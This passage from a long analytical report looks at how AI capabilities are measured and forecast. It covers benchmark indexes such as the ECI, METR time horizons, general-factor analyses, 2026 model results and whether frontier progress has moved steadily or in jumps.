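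Baherwani and colleagues found the same dependence on luck in the Pythia models, which were trained with ten random seeds at each size. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue the sequence, but all ten learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models usually learned it earlier. All these models are tiny by current standards, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times. So we don't know how often luck determines what a frontier model can do.

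### Predicting an ability before it appears

The practical problem for a forecaster is that a row of zeros has no trend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by making the test easier. They give small models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each token, until even the weak models get some answers right. They then fit one S-shaped curve to all the results:

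accuracy = S(a × log of compute + b × amount of help + c)

Here S rises from a floor to a ceiling, and a, b and c are fitted constants. More help moves a model along the curve just as extra compute would, so testing small models with a lot of help shows the shape of the part of the curve they could not reach alone. Setting the help to zero gives the forecast for a large model without help.

In one test, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast a larger model's score on a set of school mathematics problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The larger model scored 25.9%, and their forecast was within 3 percentage points of that. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low after they added models with up to a tenth of the larger model's compute. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median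 error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

Luck in training mattered here too. Using a single training run at most sizes, instead of averaging several, raised the mean error on the school mathematics problems from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs a test with worked solutions, so it can't predict abilities that nobody has thought to test. The target model in the school mathematics test was trained with only 10²³ calculations, about a twenty-fifth of what Google used for PaLM in 2022.

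Forecasting is harder outside such controlled families. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law when developers hold the training recipe fixed, but that this trend frequently breaks in realistic settings. One reason is that post-training can bring out a model's latent abilities, so models with similar compute end up with very different scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that performance on some tasks gets worse with scale, or gets worse before it improves, so no single curve fits all tasks.

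A new way of using a model can also make a forecast wrong. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so a forecast based only on model size would have missed the gain. Size still mattered, because such techniques don't help every model. Wei and colleagues report that on mathematics word problems, writing out the steps worked better than answering directly only in models trained with about 10²³ calculations or more. Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and can't yet tell whether the new forecasting methods will solve the problem.

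### What a sudden change means for a user

Rescoring the same answers with partial credit can often show whether a jump came from the metric or from the model. The GPT-3 arithmetic jumps disappear when rescored, so the metric produced them, while the leap in the Pythia models and the two groups of addition runs remain. However, the clearest jumps inside models involve narrow skills in small networks, and a benchmark that averages over thousands of varied questions will usually smooth them out.

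A jump that comes from the metric can matter as much as a jump in the underlying ability to someone who needs the whole task done. A payroll with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. Suppose a model gets 40% of steps wrong and halves its error rate every year. Its chance of completing a ten-step task goes from 0.6% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 78% over four years. The rise is steep but takes several years, and anyone who measured accuracy on single steps could have forecast it. But a company that hands over the work only when the model succeeds more than half the time would hand over none of it for the first two years and all of it in the third.

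How sudden the change feels depends on how easily people can find and fix a model's mistakes. A model that gets nine steps in ten right is already useful if a person can quickly find and fix the bad one, and it becomes steadily more useful as it improves. But if checking the work takes as long as doing it, the model is of little use until it almost never fails. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and they knew of no study that had tested whether people's judgments of a model's work have such thresholds.

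## Is general ability one quantity or many?

A jump in general ability would be a much bigger event than a jump in one narrow skill. It could happen only if one underlying ability drives the others or many separate abilities jump at the same time.

Psychologists have argued about a similar question since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, a single statistical dimension that explains much of the difference between people's scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the observation that test scores are correlated from the theory that one mental capacity causes the correlation, which the scores alone can't prove.

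### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three quantities:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its steepness. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A large α means the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, so scores rise from very low to very high over a small range of capability.

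On the scale in the original paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The formula gives these scores on three imaginary benchmarks with a steepness of 2:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 0) | 96% | 99.5% | 3 |
| Medium (D = 2) | 31% | 79% | 48 |
| Hard (D = 3) | 6% | 33% | 27 |

The same rise in capability increases scores slightly on the easy benchmark and sharply on the medium one. A large gain on a single benchmark may therefore only mean that models have reached the steep part of its curve.

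Ho and colleagues estimated all three quantities from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A program adjusted every C, D and α until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. The method still works because two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The published ECI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, gets 150.

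The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They made this assumption because it was the simplest option, then checked how well it worked. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. This number also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 62% for the typical individual benchmark.

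### One pattern behind most of the scores

Researchers can also look for a general factor without assuming one exists. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next best sum that is unrelated to the first, and so on. If scores on twelve benchmarks were unrelated, each component would capture about 8% of the variation.

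Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the ECI. The largest component captures about half the variation, and all its main weights are positive and similar in size, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well across the benchmarks. Epoch AI also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median across about 15 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

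Later studies found an even larger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid work. Among the 96 model configurations tested on all twelve, the largest component accounted for 79% of the variation. The sample contains fewer than 96 distinct models, because one model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations.

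These two results are not fully independent, because both studies took their scores from the same public leaderboard. The choice of benchmarks probably matters too, since a more varied set of tests can reveal more differences that a general factor can't explain. Zhu left out the only benchmark that used images because too few models had been tested on it, whereas Epoch AI's data include tests of video and spatial reasoning.

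Differences in release date also inflate the general factor. Among children aged 2 to 16, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, although neither causes the other. Similarly, a 2019 model will score lower than a 2025 model on almost any test. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. After he removed the effect of date from every score, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to about 60%. The adjustment also removes some real progress, since later models are better. So the general factor among models of the same age is smaller than in the headline figures, but it's still the largest pattern in the data.

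### What one number leaves out

Besides the general component, Epoch AI found one other pattern, which was borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic work (long tasks that use tools such as a web browser) but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named the pattern "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. The pattern matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

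Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry reported in May 2026 that Claude models were still better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their overall ECI would suggest. But two recent versions had mathematics scores within one point of their overall score, so the gap in mathematics may be closing.

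Small differences like these can improve predictions even when a general factor dominates. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either one general factor or three factors. By the usual statistical rules, the data supported only one factor. But three factors better predicted the hidden scores on the four work-like benchmarks when he used the simple linear methods that fitted best, reducing the squared error by about 4% of the scores' variance. This advantage reversed when he used methods based on decision trees, so it depends on the prediction method.

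Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening. On four older benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He suggests that models have begun to divide into those that search deeply for an answer and those that recall many facts.

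The evidence for this decline is thin, as Krakauer acknowledges. The 64% figure comes from four models. With four tests and four models, the largest component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. By late 2024, the best models were also near the maximum on some of these tests, which left little variation to measure. The 75% and 79% found in 2026 come from many more models and newer tests, and they don't suggest that the general factor is collapsing.

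A single scale fails much more clearly when it includes people as well as models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single value of C can put people above these models on one test and below them on the other.

A four-axis version of the ECI, fitted in August 2026, estimates four abilities for every test-taker: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and performance on older question-answering tests. Each benchmark draws on the four in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. On scientific knowledge, the best models were above every group of people, including committees of experts. On agentic work, they had about reached the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract reasoning, they had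 probably passed the average person but not the experts. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version did.

The exact positions are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs of the program gave conflicting results until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. Those assumptions don't affect the uneven profile, often called jaggedness, in which a model is far above people on some tasks and below them on others.

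People and models can also fail at different parts of the same task. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests of basic mental abilities. In one, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and tries not to reopen boxes they know are empty. People struggle to remember which boxes they have opened. The models had a full record of their moves, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest version with images. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the image came with a text description that added no new information. Across the three tests, only two of the ten models had difficulty with the same things as people. The human comparison group had just 11 people, but that doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-5's two scores.

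### GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains

A new model from the same developer shows how far abilities can move apart in a single step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for both models on many benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 7.8% | 99.9% |
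| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Astra's small gain on GPQA is evidence of almost nothing, because scores had little room left to improve. Astra barely improved on DeepSWE and LifeSciBench, even though both had plenty of room. Its gain on ARC-AGI-3 is very large, but OpenAI changed two settings for that test. OpenAI says the new settings better match real use and don't specifically target the benchmark.

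Astra also did worse than three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam. With tools, it scored 57.2%, while they scored between 63.6% and 65.0%. OpenAI gives no score on this test for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result doesn't show whether Astra was worse than that model too.

Astra did get worse on another test, GDPval-AA, which uses tasks from 44 occupations. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell by about 45 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. Astra took about 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may simply have done less work on each one. Artificial Analysis also measured a fall from 72% to 68% on DeepSWE, where OpenAI had reported a small gain. When the true difference is this small, whether a model appears to have improved can depend on how the tester runs it.

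The choice of benchmarks also affects how models compare overall. On the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in OpenAI's table, Astra was 0.3 points ahead of Sol and 4.5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the version that Artificial Analysis used for its own announcement, Astra was 6 points ahead of Sol and tied with Fable 5.1.

According to Barry, Astra scored 166 on the ECI, compared with 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for single subjects. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. These gaps are tiny compared with the progress models have made since 2023. But the 6-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores is three times its overall lead over Fable 5.1, so a buyer can't tell from the overall ranking which model is better for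 a particular job.

A single release can be an ordinary step in general ability and a very large jump on one test. Astra's 4-point gain over Sol equals less than four months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. But the score on ARC-AGI-3 went from near the bottom to the top between the same two models.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in models' scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all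 of them.

Each explanation fits part of AI's history. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, was better at Go than any person and could do nothing else. Later, training large language models just to predict text from the web let them beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Most benchmark results look the same in both worlds. When Google released Gemini 3, it announced the best scores to date on nineteen varied benchmarks. One deep ability could have produced that result, and so could nineteen separate efforts. The two explanations make different predictions in other situations:

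- On a new kind of test that no developer has trained for, a deep ability would make scores follow the general index. In a contingent world, strong models could do badly.
- If a developer trains a model only on mathematics, a deep ability would also raise its scores in law or biology. In a contingent world, those scores would hardly move.
- If developers stop paying for data in one subject, progress there would continue in a deep world and stall in a contingent one.

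Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not by itself make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' investment in training data and practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy these if every skill improved without targeted training. This evidence isn't decisive either, since training on one industry's tasks could still help with others.

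An unfamiliar test would be better evidence, but outsiders don't know what developers put in their training data, so they can't tell which tests are new to a model. Tests that the best models fail also attract the most attention, which makes abilities look more separate than they are.

The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come close to what is needed, and their results are mixed. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on eleven standard benchmarks, as we would expect if both depended on a deep ability. But scores on the visual pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are similar. Before Astra, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although both were among the strongest general-purpose models. Astra then scored close to the maximum, but outsiders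 can't tell whether this was because it was a better general model or because it had more practice on similar puzzles.

Developers could settle much of this by training copies of one model on different subjects and measuring how much each copy improves in every other subject. The answer will probably lie between the two extremes, and the amount of spillover strongly affects the chance of a sudden jump. If a 10-point gain in mathematics brought 8-point gains in most other subjects, one breakthrough could raise general ability all at once, but if it brought 1-point gains, a general jump would need breakthroughs in many subjects at about the same time.

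Epoch AI expects abilities to keep rising broadly even in a contingent world, where each ability needs its own data and compute, as long as developers can pay for both. In that world, a fall in funding would slow progress across all abilities.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, the question of whether one number can stand for general ability became part of a debate about safety. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss, measured after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning:

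perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity on private code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7.

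Pachocki's reasoning is close to the deep view. He argues that the many techniques developers use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of data. If so, the quality of a model's predictions should show how capable it can become. He proposes that developers agree on limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for such limits a week later.

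Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he argued that it is a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code.

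His best evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The whole difference in score came from later training and from letting the model reason before it answers. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

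The timing of recent progress supports his point that loss leaves something out. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss showed no such change until February 2026, when it began to fall about seven times faster. The loss therefore gave no sign of the arrival of reasoning models, though it did reveal a sudden improvement in pre-training that might not have been clear from the ECI alone.

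By Kaplan's own account, though, Pachocki's proposal would combine loss with other measurements rather than use it as a single yardstick. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who doubts it is exactly the right measure but prefers it to counting compute, because much of the recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

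The developers' figures also can't be compared yet, because each company tests its models on its own code. Independent evaluators could fix that by testing every model on the same private text. They would still need a separate measure of what reinforcement learning adds, since any limit based on loss alone would treat GPT-4o and o1 as equally capable.

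## Have frontier models since 2023 improved steadily or in jumps?

Many curves can closely fit the data from a few dozen past models, so a good fit is weak evidence that progress has changed pace. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI used a harder test by fitting eight curves to the earlier data and comparing how well each predicted later models.

### Testing curves on later models

The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, the coding test that allows only five attempts. In the formulas below, t is the number of years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are fitted constants.

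| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two straight lines | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and the rest | Constant within each group |
| Line with a possible bend | a + bt, with a different b after one date | Constant on each side of the bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
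| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The extra pace grows by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its prediction errors for models released in the next six months. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time to the fitting data, until the data ran out. The test counts only errors on later models, so a flexible curve can't score best just by fitting the earlier ones closely.

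Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One kept only record-setting models, and another filled in the days between records with a sloping line, so that a burst of small releases would not look like faster progress.

The pair of straight lines did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, with the one-off jump and faster pace described earlier. A single straight line did best on WeirdML. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines on each of the first three measures, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't establish the shape of the speed-up. The shape matters a great deal for forecasts, because the pair of lines continues at a constant pace while a hyperbola reaches infinity on a fixed date.

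The curves also can't separate the effects of heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and extra compute per answer, because developers adopted all three within a few months.

In September 2026, Epoch AI refitted the two lines to newer ECI data and got the slopes quoted earlier, 14 and 6 points a year (its published trend values imply 14.2 and 6.4 before rounding). Thirteen reasoning models set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, and all were within about 2.2 points of the faster line, which is less than two months of progress. This is partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to these same models. But a lasting jump of half a year's progress in the middle of the period would have put several of them more than 2.2 points from any straight line.

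The slower line is less certain. It is based on ten models and ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. Nobody knows how fast the frontier would have moved without reasoning models.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit than the ECI. To find out how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on every task six times and fits this curve to the results:

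chance of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function from the ECI formula. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If α is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to h ÷ (h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

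METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and that AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

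The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score it. The people who set the times knew no more about the project than a new freelancer would. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

In March 2025, METR reported that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Writers now often quote four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, shows where the difference comes from:

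| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

About half of the fall from seven months to four comes from leaving out the years before 2023, when progress was slower, and the rest comes from the new tasks. The figure for the whole period did not change, partly because METR could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it reused their old scores.

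With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models were the same. This made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The choice of tasks alone can therefore make the measured trend about a fifth faster, so a small change in the doubling time is weak evidence that the pace of progress has changed.

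The test's main weakness is now its long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, as the best models had become too capable for the test.

Until then, the two main scales agreed closely. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that when the ECI launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14.2 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 129 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023.

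### How far ahead of trend were the biggest advances?

The trend lines make it possible to size each candidate for a jump:

months ahead = 12 × (score − trend value on the release date) ÷ points per year

This differs slightly from AI Impacts' formula, which starts from the previous record instead of a fitted line. The table measures the first three models against the slower line and the others against the faster one.

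| Model | Release | ECI score | Trend value | Points per year | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | 6.4 | 6 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 6.4 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 14.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | About 174 | 167.9 | 14.2 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 174 | 168.2 | 14.2 | 5 |

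GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model has led for nearly as long. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 in February 2024 by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The slow trend line for 2023 and 2024 is therefore fitted to scores that rose more like steps, with GPT-4 above the line and Claude 3 Opus below it.

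**The first reasoning models.** When o1-mini appeared, its score was not strong evidence of a break from the trend. It was 4 points above the slower line but within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that month, which reached up to nearly 138. The interval allows for errors in the scores and for models scattering around the line. The full o1 appeared three months later and scored 142.7, above the interval's upper limit of about 139 and 16 months ahead of the slower line. The gap from the slower line doubled in those three months because the pace had changed as well as the level.

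The largest deviation in the table is sixteen months, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. That figure slightly understates how far the change departed from the earlier trend. Several of the ordinary models used to draw the slower line came out after o1-mini and raised it, so a forecaster in mid-2024 would have drawn a lower line and found a larger deviation.

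In April 2026, Anthropic announced **Claude Mythos Preview** and published its own version of the ECI, which mixes internal tests with public ones. Anthropic's models had been improving at about 15.7 points a year on that scale. If the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, the pace afterwards is 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast. Two months at that pace equal 8.6 months at the earlier one, which is the source of the claim that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two. This would put Mythos Preview about six and a half months ahead of the earlier trend.

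The calculation is fragile because two models released close together can produce almost any slope. If the bend comes one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the pace increases by a factor of only 1.86. Scores read off Anthropic's chart put Mythos Preview about 8 points above Opus 4.6. That is six months of progress at the earlier pace, made in two months, which puts Mythos Preview four months ahead of the earlier trend.

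Anthropic's own models are also easier to beat than the industry's best. On Epoch AI's public scale, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, a point behind an OpenAI model released the same day. Adding the 8 points gives Mythos Preview roughly 163 in early April, when the industry-wide trend was at 159.5. That put it about 3.5 points, or three months, ahead of the trend.

Later models suggest a one-time jump rather than a lasting increase in the pace of improvement. Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored in line with the company's old trend. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, half a point above the ordinary trend. If the frontier had climbed at 67 points a year from April, it would have passed 170 by then. Anthropic attributed the advance to human research and said it didn't know whether the faster pace would last.

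METR's tests could not show whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If horizons double every 89 days, going from 12 hours to 16 takes 37 days. Mythos Preview came 61 days after Opus 4.6, so a horizon of exactly 16 hours would put it slightly behind the trend. A horizon of 55 hours would put it more than four months ahead, and one of 8.5 hours more than three months behind. One forecast that accepted the 8.6-month figure had predicted 87 hours, well above the top of METR's range.

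Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week apart in November 2026. Both scored about 174 on the ECI, 6 points above the trend. Mollick (2026) wrote about using Fable 5.2 before its launch in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* on 9 November. He called the model "almost" AGI by a definition limited to intellectual work on a computer.

Both scores were slightly surprising, since they were at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% interval for 12 November, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1. Two rival developers reaching the same level within days is better evidence than one model doing so, because a lucky result for one would not raise the other's score.

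However, an error in the scale could raise both. Epoch AI recalculates every score whenever it adds models or tests, so old scores can change. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra at its release, but Epoch AI later listed it at 169. The trend line in the table uses data from 1 September. If the November scores include the same 3-point rise and the trend line does not, the true lead is about 3 points, or two and a half months.

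Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports a sizeable gain on a separate index. It puts GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 and 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, which was only about two months old. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. So the November advance is probably real, though its size on the ECI is uncertain by a factor of two. It's also too recent to classify as a one-off step or another change of pace. The September trend line reaches 174 in April 2027. If the frontier is still near 174 then, the advance was a one-off step, and if it is far higher, the pace has changed again.

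### Scales that change with the models

All these calculations assume that a point on the ECI represents the same gain in capability at 170 as at 130. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property.

One more degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but exam points don't work this way. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but that doesn't make them 50% better. The size of an ECI unit depends on the S-shaped function that Epoch AI chose and on the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Lewis accepts that using another reasonable function would change the broad picture very little, and his more serious objection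 concerns the tests.

Benchmark designers want their tests to separate the best current models, so tests change as models improve. Suppose ability grows at a constant rate, but newer tests separate models more sharply, so the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score. The ECI formula can correct for this only if it assumes the right shape for the curves relating ability to score. If it doesn't, steady progress could look like acceleration, and a slowdown could look like steady progress.

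Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, all areas where these models do well. In the ECI data, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The mix of benchmarks is still changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more for the index in July.

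METR's test also joins different kinds of task. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the others are longer projects that chain many actions together. As with the ten-step tasks described earlier, a small gain in reliability raises success on the long projects much more than on the short actions. Progress on METR's scale speeds up at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore agree because both are distorted in the same way, in which case their agreement does not independently confirm a speed-up. WeirdML, a single test rather than several joined together, shows no break, as this explanation would predict.

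Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks would also look steeper if the ECI were working properly and the tests had improved. He did not try the most direct check, refitting the index separately on older and newer benchmarks. The WeirdML result fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, since developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tests like it.

He also objects to treating minutes as a unit of capability. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that 426-minute gain would exceed everything AI had achieved up to Opus 4.5. Lewis proposes that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A mathematics student needs seconds for a multiplication and perhaps days for a hard proof, yet nobody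 thinks the proof takes thousands of times as much ability. If he is right, time horizons would grow exponentially even if models improved at a constant rate, because of how human task time relates to difficulty. METR's doubling times would still correctly describe which tasks models can do.

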